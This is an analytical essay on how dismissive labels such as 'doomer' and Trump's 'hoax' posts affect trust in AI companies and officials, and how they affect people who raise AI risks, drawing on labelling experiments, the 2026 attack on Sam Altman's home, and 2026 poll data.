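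Anderson and colleagues had expected something like this. People who know little about a subject tend to judge it by their existing values, and hostile comments may encourage them to do so and ignore the information in front of them.

An average can hide this pattern. In an invented example, supporters of a technology rate its risk at 4 out of 10 after polite comments and 3.5 after rude ones, while opponents rate it at 6 and 6.5. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 5 in both cases. A pollster who looked only at the average would report that rudeness had no effect, although the gap between the groups had grown by a full point. Trump's "Hoax Buster" posts could have had this effect, calming people who already liked AI and alarming those who didn't, with little change in the national figures.

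That is a guess, and the experiment differs from Trump's posts in important ways. The rude comments came from strangers on a website, not from a president whom half the readers had voted for. Anderson and colleagues also thought that knowing a subject well might weaken the effect, and far more Americans have a settled view of AI today than had one of nanotechnology at the time of the experiment. They also measured how risky people thought the technology was, not whether people trusted anyone.

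### Does a label make a claim less believable?

In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, Wood (2016) was surprised to find that calling an idea a "conspiracy theory" did not reduce belief in it. This is the best-tested of the dismissive labels, a group that includes "doomer". Politicians and commentators seem to assume that such labels make people stop listening.

In his first experiment, 150 Americans judged how likely various claims were. Fifteen concerned cover-ups and abuses of power in general, and five referred to real events, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments on people without their consent. He called the claims "conspiracy theories" for some participants and "ideas" for the others. People might already have made up their minds about such claims, so in the second experiment he gave 802 Americans an invented news story in which Canada's ruling party denied using public money to pay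 for its re-election. The headline referred either to "conspiracy theories" or to "corruption allegations". Participants then rated, among other things, how likely, plausible and convincing the accusations were.

| What people judged | Average with the label "conspiracy theory" | Average with a neutral label | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| General claims of cover-ups and abuses | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1 to 5 |
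| Real conspiracies from American history | 3.34 | 3.23 | 1 to 5 |
| The invented Canadian scandal | 4.81 | 4.89 | 1 to 7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The second experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small effect, and its results make it unlikely that the label lowered the ratings by more than about a quarter of a point out of seven. Wood suggested that films and novels have made conspiracy theories seem romantic, or that people now use the term so loosely that it has lost its stigma.

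Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the first experiment with 170 Americans. As well as asking whether participants agreed with the claims, they now asked whether other people would take the claims seriously, dismiss them or ridicule those who believed them. Only one of the 14 comparisons showed a difference, about what chance alone would produce.

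At the end, Douglas and colleagues asked participants what term the survey had used for the claims. Of the people who had read about "ideas", 42 wrongly remembered "conspiracy theories", while only one person made the opposite mistake. Many people evidently supply the label themselves. The label still had no effect when the researchers left out everyone who had misremembered, so this habit probably doesn't explain why adding the label changes nothing.

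They then tested the reverse possibility, that people call a claim a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it. Among 199 students at a British university, those who agreed less with a set of claims were more inclined to call them conspiracy theories, though the correlations were weak (about −0.2). The next two experiments, with 150 and 151 Americans, varied how plausible the claims were. For example, one version of a claim said North Korea had hijacked the missing Malaysian airliner MH370, and the other said a black hole had consumed it. People were clearly more willing to call the less plausible claims conspiracy theories. In the last experiment, plausibility explained 16% of the variation in how readily people called a claim a conspiracy theory, and 24% in how readily they called its believers conspiracy theorists.

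This suggests that a label may fail to persuade because listeners learn from experience that sceptics use it, so they take it as information about the speaker. If "doomer" works in the same way, an executive who uses it mostly tells people that he isn't worried, which they could have guessed. Douglas and colleagues mention research in which some people who believe in conspiracies tended to think that others use the label "conspiracy theorist" deliberately to hide things or shut down debate. These people see being called a conspiracy theorist as further evidence of the conspiracy.

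Harsher wording may have more effect. In a later survey, 1,000 American adults each rated one of three statements about whether Lee Harvey Oswald had help in killing President Kennedy. Average belief that he did was 6.25 out of 10 with no mention of conspiracy theories, 6.22 with the "conspiracy theory" described as justified, and 4.78 with the belief described as "unjustified" and "just another conspiracy theory". The drop is about half a standard deviation, far larger than any effect Wood found.

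Scorn may therefore work on some listeners. But agreeing with the third statement meant *rejecting* the conspiracy, while agreeing with either of the others meant accepting it. Some survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, and they would have counted as believers in the first two groups and as sceptics in the third. The word "unjustified" may also have mattered as much as the label. This experiment is a good reason not to treat Wood's result as final, but it doesn't show that the word "just" changes people's minds on its own.

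Other labels may also have stronger effects. Douglas and colleagues note that "fake news" does seem to immediately affect whether people think a story is true. They also point out that their samples contained few strong believers, and that a label that has no effect in one survey might still shape attitudes after years of repetition, by dividing people into the sensible and the irrational.

A label can also silence people without changing their minds. Douglas and colleagues describe a French study in which people assigned to write in support of conspiracy theories about the 2015 *Charlie Hebdo* shooting were more afraid of social exclusion than people assigned to criticise them. Both groups saw the label, so the study doesn't isolate its effect, but it shows that holding a position others look down on can frighten people. Someone might still believe that AI is dangerous, and her friends might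 still believe her, but she could decide not to bring it up at work. Wood's experiments would have shown no effect on belief and missed the effect on whether people speak up.

"Doomer" is also a label for a person, whereas Wood, like Douglas and colleagues in their first study, applied the label "conspiracy theory" to claims. None of these experiments labelled someone and then measured that person's standing in the debate.

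### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference between vaccines and AI is that experts agree vaccines are safe but disagree about the dangers of AI. An enormous amount of evidence and nearly all of her profession support an official who says that the standard vaccines are safe. Researchers disagree about whether AI could escape human control or cause extinction, and some of the most worried are people who build it. An AI company that reassured the public as firmly as a good vaccine campaign does would be claiming an agreement that doesn't exist, and so would someone who told the public that experts know disaster is coming.

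BSE in the late 1980s is a better comparison, since the inquiry called it "a known hazard to cattle and an unknown hazard to humans". AI also has known hazards, and nobody knows how far the unknown ones extend. The inquiry's criticisms apply fairly well to AI because they don't depend on what the danger turns out to be. Speakers should say when their estimate of a risk has changed and mention the precautions that a claim of safety depends on.

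People would lose trust in similar reassurances about AI in a different way, however. The fear about beef was specific, and within ten years doctors had found patients with the disease. Evidence will emerge in a similar way for some worries about AI, such as job losses or biased hiring software. It won't for the fear of extinction, because a year without disaster proves little to someone who thinks the danger lies in more capable systems, and if that person is right, there may be no survivors to lose trust. People are more likely to lose faith in reassurances about extinction because of smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and they will disagree about how much those incidents prove.

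AI companies also create the risk and are its main assessors. Vaccine manufacturers test their own products, but regulators examine the results, and public health agencies do much of the communication with the public. Petersen and colleagues measured trust in health authorities, which don't make vaccines. When an AI company offers vague reassurance, listeners have a reason to discount it before they hear it. We can't tell from the older experiments whether this makes vagueness more damaging than it was for vaccines, because it confirms what people suspected, or less damaging, because the company had little trust to lose.

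Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both farming and food. The BSE inquiry cleared it of a policy of favouring farmers over consumers, but public confidence fell anyway, and the new Food Standards Agency took over food safety. An AI company that tests its own models could also be distrusted even if its tests are honest, because better wording wouldn't remove its conflict of interest.

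Finally, the people being dismissed are different. Someone who dismisses a worry about vaccines is often a doctor talking to a parent. In the AI debate, investors and politicians call company heads and leading researchers "doomers", as well as frightened parents, and they often know less about the technology than the people they mock. Most of the older research doesn't cover that situation. König and Jucks's study comes closest, because its participants watched a dispute about science and had to decide whom to believe.

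## How does dismissal affect the people who raise AI risks?

A woman who raises AI risks at a public meeting can go home and never mention AI again, but a researcher who publishes warnings about it can't drop the subject as easily because her career depends on it. Dismissal could change what either of them does next and what other people think of them. Other people's opinions matter more for the researcher, who needs strangers to take her seriously.

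Some of the people who publicly warn about AI risks work for AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company spokesman who mocks "doomers" may therefore be mocking his own colleagues. But the letter doesn't show how dismissal affects people, because the signatories may have signed for reasons unrelated to dismissal, and anyone silenced by ridicule probably wouldn't have signed.

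Several campaigners and at least one employee described their reactions in April 2026, during an argument over whether warnings about AI had led to violence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on Friday 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that, according to federal officials, he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document about humanity's "impending extinction" and a plan to kill Altman.

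Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Rodriguez, Associated Press, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*, 2026). In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

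People started blaming one another within days of the attack. Altman suggested that a critical magazine article about him had contributed to it, a suggestion Mother Jones (2026) called unsubstantiated. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite".

On the Tuesday after the attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible", and that voicing some of these ideas in public does "have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). He described two extreme groups, one that expects AI to let everybody live in beachside homes and paint watercolours, and the "doomers", who he said have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity".

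Lehane also gave reasons, saying that people had made extreme predictions about AI that had not come true and that the industry needed to explain much better how AI would benefit people and their families. According to a second-hand summary of the interview in the Korean outlet Digital Today, he also conceded that the industry's own failed predictions had increased distrust, and that jobs, the cost of living and harm to children were major concerns.

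Reports differ on whom Lehane was criticising. Angelo presents his remarks mainly as a request for the industry to tone down its own messages. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) joins his remark about consequences to the one about doomers, which makes him seem to blame doomers for the attack. It is sensible to ask executives not to predict mass unemployment without good evidence, but telling campaigners that their warnings lead to firebombings is a serious accusation, and Lehane gives no evidence for it in the quoted remarks.

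His description of doomers is also inaccurate, since someone can think very well of humanity and still fear that a machine will destroy it. His point about failed predictions is stronger, but it applies best to people who gave a date that has passed. Many people who fear extinction are worried about systems that nobody has built yet. A warning could also have terrible consequences and still be true.

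### The critics' replies

The most common reply was that AI executives had issued the same warnings. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". He later said the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". If frightening talk is to blame for the attack, OpenAI shares the blame. This is a good answer to the accusation that outsiders alone had created a climate of fear, but it doesn't show that such talk is harmless.

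Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making models reflect human values, publicly disagreed with Lehane. He wrote on X that it was bad for public debate "to lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'", as quoted in Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*. Wolfe wanted the company to earn trust by being honest about risks and uncertainty. After reading Lehane's full quotes, he wrote that his impression had changed because Lehane had clearly accepted that people had legitimate reasons to ask questions.

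Wolfe's change of mind shows why it is risky to judge such remarks from extracts. But most people who saw the word "doomers" in a headline or a post won't have looked up the interview. A speaker who answers worries carefully for half an hour but uses one such label may still seem dismissive to almost everyone who hears about the interview.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, objected to treating talk of extinction as incitement, since a rule against it would apply whether or not the danger was real. He also told some people on his own side to stop calling AI developers "murderers" and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves. He distinguished "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", which is a claim about cause and effect, from "anyone building it is a mass murderer", which is a claim about guilt. Only the second directs hatred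 at the developers, though an angry reader could easily get to it from the first.

### Silence, defiance and lost faith

People may respond to dismissal by falling silent. Suppose six of the ten people in an office are worried about AI, but each of the six thinks only two others are. If they speak up only when they think most of the office agrees, none of them will say anything, and the silence will make each of them surer of being in a minority. One joke about doomers could start this. Worry about AI is more common than a worried person may think, as the Quinnipiac poll showed.

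Stop AI is a small protest group that wants to end the development of advanced AI. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that after the firebombing some members were anxious and worried about being too closely associated with the attack. This is the closest the campaigners' accounts come to describing self-censorship, but she didn't say that anyone had stopped speaking, and fear of being linked to a firebombing is different from fear of ridicule. The French study of people who had to defend conspiracy theories offers similarly indirect evidence, because it measured fear of exclusion rather than whether people stayed silent.

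An employee has more to lose, because her boss might be among the people who laugh at her. Wolfe still spoke up, contradicting a senior executive under his own name. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that, in the same week, an anonymous X account called Roon, which many people believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher, complained that AI labs were "burning" public trust to score points against one another. We can't tell from posts like these how common silence is, because employees who keep quiet don't post anything.

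Some people respond to dismissal by pushing back. Psychologists call this reactance. People who feel that someone is trying to take away a freedom, such as saying what they think, may become more determined to use it. Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, told Duffy that his group would "double down" on peaceful, lawful advocacy. Sizemore thought nonviolent organising was now "all the more important". Holly Elmore, who runs the separate group PauseAI US, said she felt "really smeared" by the connection to the attack.

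These statements are consistent with reactance, but equally consistent with ordinary commitment. All three people lead campaigns and were speaking to reporters, so they were unlikely to say they were giving up. They were also reacting to both a violent crime and the accusations that followed it. Casual supporters who found the episode embarrassing could have left quietly, and reporters would not have interviewed them.

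Mowshowitz also collected dismissive messages in which people taunted those worried about AI for *not* being violent. One person asked Elmore why she didn't "go bomb a data center" if stopping AI was so important. Others said that anyone who truly expected extinction would attack AI researchers, so people who condemned violence must be cowards or frauds. A campaigner who accepts this argument has no good reply, because she is dangerous if she supports violence and insincere if she opposes it.

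The argument assumes that violence would work and that a large enough danger would justify it. Mowshowitz rejects both assumptions and quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Mowshowitz says that nearly everyone who fears extinction has firmly opposed violence. If so, the taunts have not pushed many people into violence, but they are still reckless to say to a frightened stranger.

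The third possible response is to lose faith in the process. People care about how an institution reaches a decision as well as what it decides, and someone who has had a proper hearing may accept a result she dislikes. Someone who has been dismissed may conclude that she was never going to get a hearing. This response affects perceived legitimacy more than trust in any particular speaker. She may think the company or the government has no right to decide, even if she still believes it is competent.

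Wright argues that something like this has happened, and that some worried people are infuriated by seeing rich and powerful people block serious discussion of regulation in their own interests. His main example is an episode of the podcast *All In* in which Brad Gerstner, an investor whose firm has stakes worth billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that AI needs little regulation. Wright also mentions Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Wright offers no interviews or survey data, so this is an informed guess about how people feel. If he is right, politeness would do little to help, because a campaigner who always got courteous replies from a company could still lose faith in it when its president's money helped defeat a bill she supported.

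### Can frightening talk lead to violence, or can being ignored?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, blames the warnings. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even if nobody calls for violence. She also pointed to an earlier scare, in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed him from the group that year.

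The April case offers some evidence for her view. The document police say they found was about extinction, and the accused man had spent time in online forums about AI risk. In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's public chat server that "we are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". No report describes anyone mocking his fears or refusing to hear them. What is known about this one man therefore supports blaming frightening ideas more than it supports blaming dismissal.

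The evidence about the suspect's motives is still weak. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect posted 34 messages in about two years, that none explicitly called for violence, and that he had no role in the group. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows whether the group's rhetoric influenced him or whether he came to the group because he already believed it. If his lawyer is right that he was experiencing psychosis, he might have fixed on some other fear if he had never heard of AI.

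According to Stop AI, he joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group said yes, and he stopped posting. The forum enforced its rule but apparently lost any chance to influence him afterwards. PauseAI, which has an obvious interest in saying so, argues that peaceful movements give frightened people something constructive to do, and that without them there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone".

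A single attack is also hard to interpret because so many people fear AI. In the spring poll that Jain reported, 27% of registered voters, or tens of millions of people, thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the belief by itself is a very poor predictor of violence, but frightening rhetoric could still have a rare effect. As an invented example, if 40 million people hold the belief and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, we would expect 0.4 attacks a year. If frightening rhetoric raised the chance to 1 in 20 million, we would expect two. A year with exactly one attack would be about equally likely in both cases (27%), so one attack can't show whether rhetoric has made violence five times as common or has had no effect. Blaming the attack on dismissal runs into the same problem, because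 huge numbers of people have also heard their fears mocked.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, is more worried about what happens when people aren't heard. He told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who opposed machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after others ignored their concerns. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he argues that "ignoring, condemning, or repressing" people's concerns about technology might increase the risk of extremism. By his account, researchers don't yet have a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks, so they can't easily check whether violence is more common where people feel ignored. The Luddites are only one case, and they had also lost income, which could also help explain their violence.

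Some of the violence he describes has little to do with dismissal. Anarchist groups in France and Germany have claimed or allegedly carried out sabotage of electricity supplies, and many anti-technology extremists want to eliminate modern technology. A respectful reply about chatbot safety would mean nothing to them. His argument applies better to people who have a specific complaint and haven't yet decided how to pursue it.

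A third explanation is the industry's boasts. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, an extremism researcher quoted by The National (2026), said that businessmen who describe AI as disruptive and inevitable can create desperation in people vulnerable to extremism. This message is nearly the opposite of "it's just autocomplete", because the speaker agrees that AI will change everything but leaves the listener no say in it. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, similarly connects anger about AI to fears of job losses and a feeling that institutions aren't responding.

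Other incidents fit this explanation better than Weiss-Blatt's. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis council member who had backed a local data centre. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres. Many opponents of data centres are angry about electricity bills and noise, and talk of extinction can't explain that anger. But Indianapolis police had not named a suspect or a motive, so it is too early to use the shooting as evidence for any of the three explanations.

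Jordyn Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, wants AI leaders to be open about risks while avoiding "doomerism", and argues that the discussion should rest on "facts and not fear". This is reasonable advice about tone, but it doesn't cover what to do when someone believes the facts are frightening.

### What "doomer" does to a campaigner's reputation

Three days after the attack, the *Fortune* headline on a report by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, described the accused man as "a 20-year-old AI doomer". Lehane also used the word "doomer" that week, for one side of the debate. Readers who first saw the word in that headline might think of firebombs when they next heard it applied to a computer scientist. PauseAI complained that some commentators had called the suspect a "PauseAI activist",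 though he had only posted on a server that anyone could join.

American law enforcement agencies use a more serious label. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes unpublished intelligence reports in which they warn of "anti-tech extremism" at a time of public anger about AI, data centres and lost jobs. Some such extremists exist, but if police or journalists apply the term loosely, an ordinary worried person may decide that joining a campaign isn't worth the risk. Lubrano warns against treating people who want regulation as extremists, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that groups such as PauseAI reflect genuine public concern and don't necessarily lead to radicalisation.

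The "conspiracy theory" experiments didn't measure how much a label lowers a campaigner's standing with bystanders, so the size of that effect is unclear. An executive who uses such a label may also damage his own reputation, as the rude speaker did in the study of aggressive language. The events of April can't isolate either effect, because people heard the label and the news of a firebombing at the same time, and the crime alone could have put them off anyone who talked about extinction.

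The attack may have helped the movement's moderate campaigners. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible. He thought the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage", even as people criticised its radical fringe. Fournes, however, feared that such attacks would make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad.

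A woman with a petition looks very reasonable next to someone accused of firebombing a house, but much less so to bystanders who think the two belong to the same movement. Calling them both "doomers" encourages that mistake.

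## Is dismissive talk the reason for low trust in AI companies and officials?

Nearly three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and more than half of registered voters think the Trump administration hasn't taken the risks of AI seriously enough. Executives and officials who mocked people's fears could explain these results, but all the evidence is indirect, and the polls fit several other explanations at least as well. Americans had also grown more negative about AI months before Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026.

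### How low is trust, and has it fallen?

The Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, which has the clearest figures on trust, found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figures, so the poll doesn't show whether trust in these leaders has been falling for years or has always been this low.

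Trust in what AI tells people has a longer record. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 21% of adults thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. That was about the same as in April 2025, even though the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% over those eleven months.

Expecting harm from AI is easy to confuse with lacking trust. For example, people sometimes cite a Pew Research Center figure of 17% as the share of Americans who trust AI, but it is the share who expect AI to benefit the United States. Someone can expect AI to benefit the country and still not believe what AI companies say.

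Expectations also vary a great deal from poll to poll. In March, YouGov (2026) found that three times as many Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society as positive ones. Two months later, YouGov (2026) found twice as many pessimists as optimists about AI's long-term effects. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of mostly the same people, taken four months apart. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September poll by Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos.

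| When (2026) | Source | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Effect on the US over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| March | YouGov | Effects on society | 47% | 16% |
| March | Quinnipiac University Poll | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | 34% |
| May | YouGov | Long-term effects on society | 51% | 25% |
| June–July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% |
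| September | International Business Times | Current effect on society | 39% | 11% |
| September | Quinnipiac University Poll | Harm or good in daily life | 53% | 34% |

Much of the difference between Quinnipiac's 55% in March and the 39% that Reuters and Ipsos found in September comes from the wording of the questions, so it doesn't show that Americans became much more optimistic over the summer. Quinnipiac's respondents chose between more harm and more good, whereas Annenberg also let people say that the good and bad effects would be equal, and about a third did. Only changes in the same pollster's results on the same question are good evidence that opinion has shifted.

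By that standard, the only large change in expected harm is the 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's polling between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, so many of the new pessimists had probably been undecided before. The rise came before Trump's September posts, so they can't explain it. Older dismissals, such as Andreessen's essays and LeCun's interviews, could still have contributed, since people had been hearing about them since 2023.

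The Edelman survey that Andrew Ng cites found that people in China were far more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. But people can embrace a technology without trusting the companies behind it. The two countries also differ in many other ways, including how safe people feel criticising official policy, so the gap can't show whether dismissive talk affects trust.

### What changed after the "hoax" posts?

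Trump published his "Hoax Buster" posts on 14 September, and several pollsters asked people about AI in the following three weeks. Two of them repeated a question from an earlier poll. Quinnipiac found that the share of people who expected harm from AI was 2 points lower than in March, which it called "little changed". Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since they began asking in March.

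Neither change is large enough to interpret. Suppose two polls each survey 1,000 randomly chosen people, and the true share giving a particular answer is 50% both times.

1. Each poll has a standard error, the typical distance between its result and the truth, of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points.
2. Both polls contain errors, so the typical error in the difference between them is √(1.58² + 1.58²), or about 2.24 points.
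3. In 95 comparisons out of 100, chance alone will produce a difference smaller than 1.96 times that figure, which is about 4.4 points.

Real polls are usually less precise. Pollsters rarely reach a perfect cross-section of the public, so they count some people's answers more than others', and this weighting makes the results less precise. Annenberg reports a "design effect" of 1.67 for its summer survey, which means its 1,320 respondents gave about as much precision as 790 people chosen at random. A design effect of that size would raise the threshold in the example from 4.4 points to about 5.7.

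Quinnipiac's margin of error in March was 3.3 points, including the effect of weighting. If its September margin was similar, the true change in expected harm was between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. A big jump in pessimism after the posts is therefore unlikely, but the polls could easily have missed a shift of a few points.

The national change can also be small when the change among some voters is larger. If Republicans are a third of adults and the posts lowered their pessimism by 9 points, the national figure would fall by only 3. Looking at Republicans separately doesn't help much, because a poll of 1,000 people would include only about 333 of them. The results for Republicans in two such polls would have to differ by nearly 10 points, after weighting, before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

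Even a clear change would be hard to attribute to Trump. Amodei had called for a slowdown two days before the posts, Altman and Musk had supported him, and the attack on Hugging Face was in the news. Quinnipiac's release begins by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press' account of another poll, describes the executives' calls for a slowdown and Trump's resistance in consecutive sentences. Many people presumably learned of the warning and the dismissal from the same article. If one raised concern and the other lowered it, the polls would show little change even though both had affected opinion.

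The poll question closest to measuring dismissal comes from early October. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 57% of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all. Many Democrats would criticise Trump on almost any subject, so Republicans' views are more informative. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same poll, reports that a third of Republicans agreed with the criticism.

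But 54% of voters made the same complaint about Congress, which had not called AI risk a hoax. If the posts had been the main reason for the 57%, far fewer voters should have complained about Congress. Voters were probably judging inaction more than words, since Congress had passed no law regulating AI. In an Associated Press interview, Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want", but she didn't mention hoaxes or doomers.

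Trump's ratings on AI are less dramatic than they look. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 19% approved of his handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. Less than two weeks later, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute, found that 31% of adults approved and 67% disapproved. In November, Reuters and Ipsos found that 26% of registered voters approved and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

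All three polls came after the posts, so they can't show how the posts affected his standing. Among people who gave a view, approval was nearly flat, at 27%, 32% and 32%. Disapproval seems to have risen by 15 points and then fallen by 11 if we also count people who were unsure, who made up 29% of the first poll and almost none of the second.

It is also unclear how much attention people were paying. In a July poll of voters, Puck (2026) found that 2% named AI the country's biggest issue and 2% named it second, while 45% put the cost of living first or second. AI was surely more prominent by mid-September. Still, many people may have had a low opinion of AI leaders for years without hearing any of them dismiss a worry.

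### Did Republicans follow Trump?

Few people have time to study AI, so some may rely on an elite cue from a politician they already support. The cue works only if voters know the politician's position and trust the politician. Voters with relevant experience of their own are also less likely to follow it. Cues can also have the opposite effect. Someone who dislikes Trump may become more worried about AI because he said there was nothing to worry about.

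If Republicans followed Trump in September while Democrats did not, the gap between the parties should have grown. Comparing YouGov's poll from May with the AP-NORC poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) suggests that it did.

| When (2026) | Source | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Quinnipiac University Poll | They are very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
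| May | YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| June–July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will be bad for the US | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| 15–16 September | *Trump and AI* | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 18–21 September | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September | Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Early October | International Business Times | They support stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |

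Between May and late September, the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast seems to have fallen by 14 points, while the share of Democrats who thought so hardly changed. The fall is probably too large to be explained by sampling error alone. This pattern is what we would expect if Republicans had followed Trump.

However, YouGov and AP-NORC are different pollsters, and their results also differ on age. In May, YouGov found that people aged 65 and over were the most likely to think AI was moving too fast, at 79%, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Ortutay and Sanders report that in September people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Trump's posts are very unlikely to have caused this reversal. More likely, the two pollsters reach somewhat different people or word their questions differently, which could also explain the fall among Republicans.

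A second comparison shows much less change. Republicans were 21 points less likely than Democrats to be "very concerned" about AI in March, and 24 points less likely to call its risks "very serious" a few days after the posts. These questions also differ, but both measure strong feelings, and the results suggest that the parties were already far apart before September.

Over a longer period, the gap between liberals and conservatives has grown because liberals became more concerned, while conservatives' concern barely changed. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In a later poll the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals may have reacted against Trump and the technology executives around him, or they may have followed their own politicians. Reassurance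 from leaders they trust may also have kept conservatives' concern flat, if news about AI would otherwise have worried them as much as it worried liberals.

Right after the posts, many Republicans either hadn't received Trump's cue or weren't following it. In the poll of 15 and 16 September, 77% of them approved of him as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. Asked which he put first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and the rest didn't know, while 73% said they put safety first themselves. Some apparently assumed that a president they liked agreed with them.

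Data centres are a better test, because people can compare what Trump says with what is being built near their homes. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* that Trump called the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax in the same week that a poll found 47% of Republicans opposed to data centres. Annenberg had already found that Republican opposition to local data centres rose from 39% in the early spring to 54% in the summer. These voters were disagreeing with their own party's leaders rather than copying the Democrats'. What Trump says seems to have limited influence on people who expect a higher electricity bill.

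### Other reasons to distrust AI companies

Dismissive talk is a particularly weak explanation for distrust of AI company leaders in September. The best-known AI executives in the news that month were mostly issuing warnings, while President Trump was using the word "hoax". Yet 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The two questions aren't equivalent, but the executives and Trump both got poor ratings despite their nearly opposite messages, which suggests that the message wasn't the main problem.

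The warnings themselves may have lowered trust. If the head of an airline said his planes might crash, passengers might admire his honesty and still refuse to board. Similarly, someone can believe Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents and conclude that a company in that position shouldn't be building them. The experiment with mock news articles supports part of this, since reading about the risks of AI made people less willing to support its development, but the researchers didn't measure trust in companies. Candour may also make people trust Amodei more and his industry less, which a question about AI leaders in general would miss.

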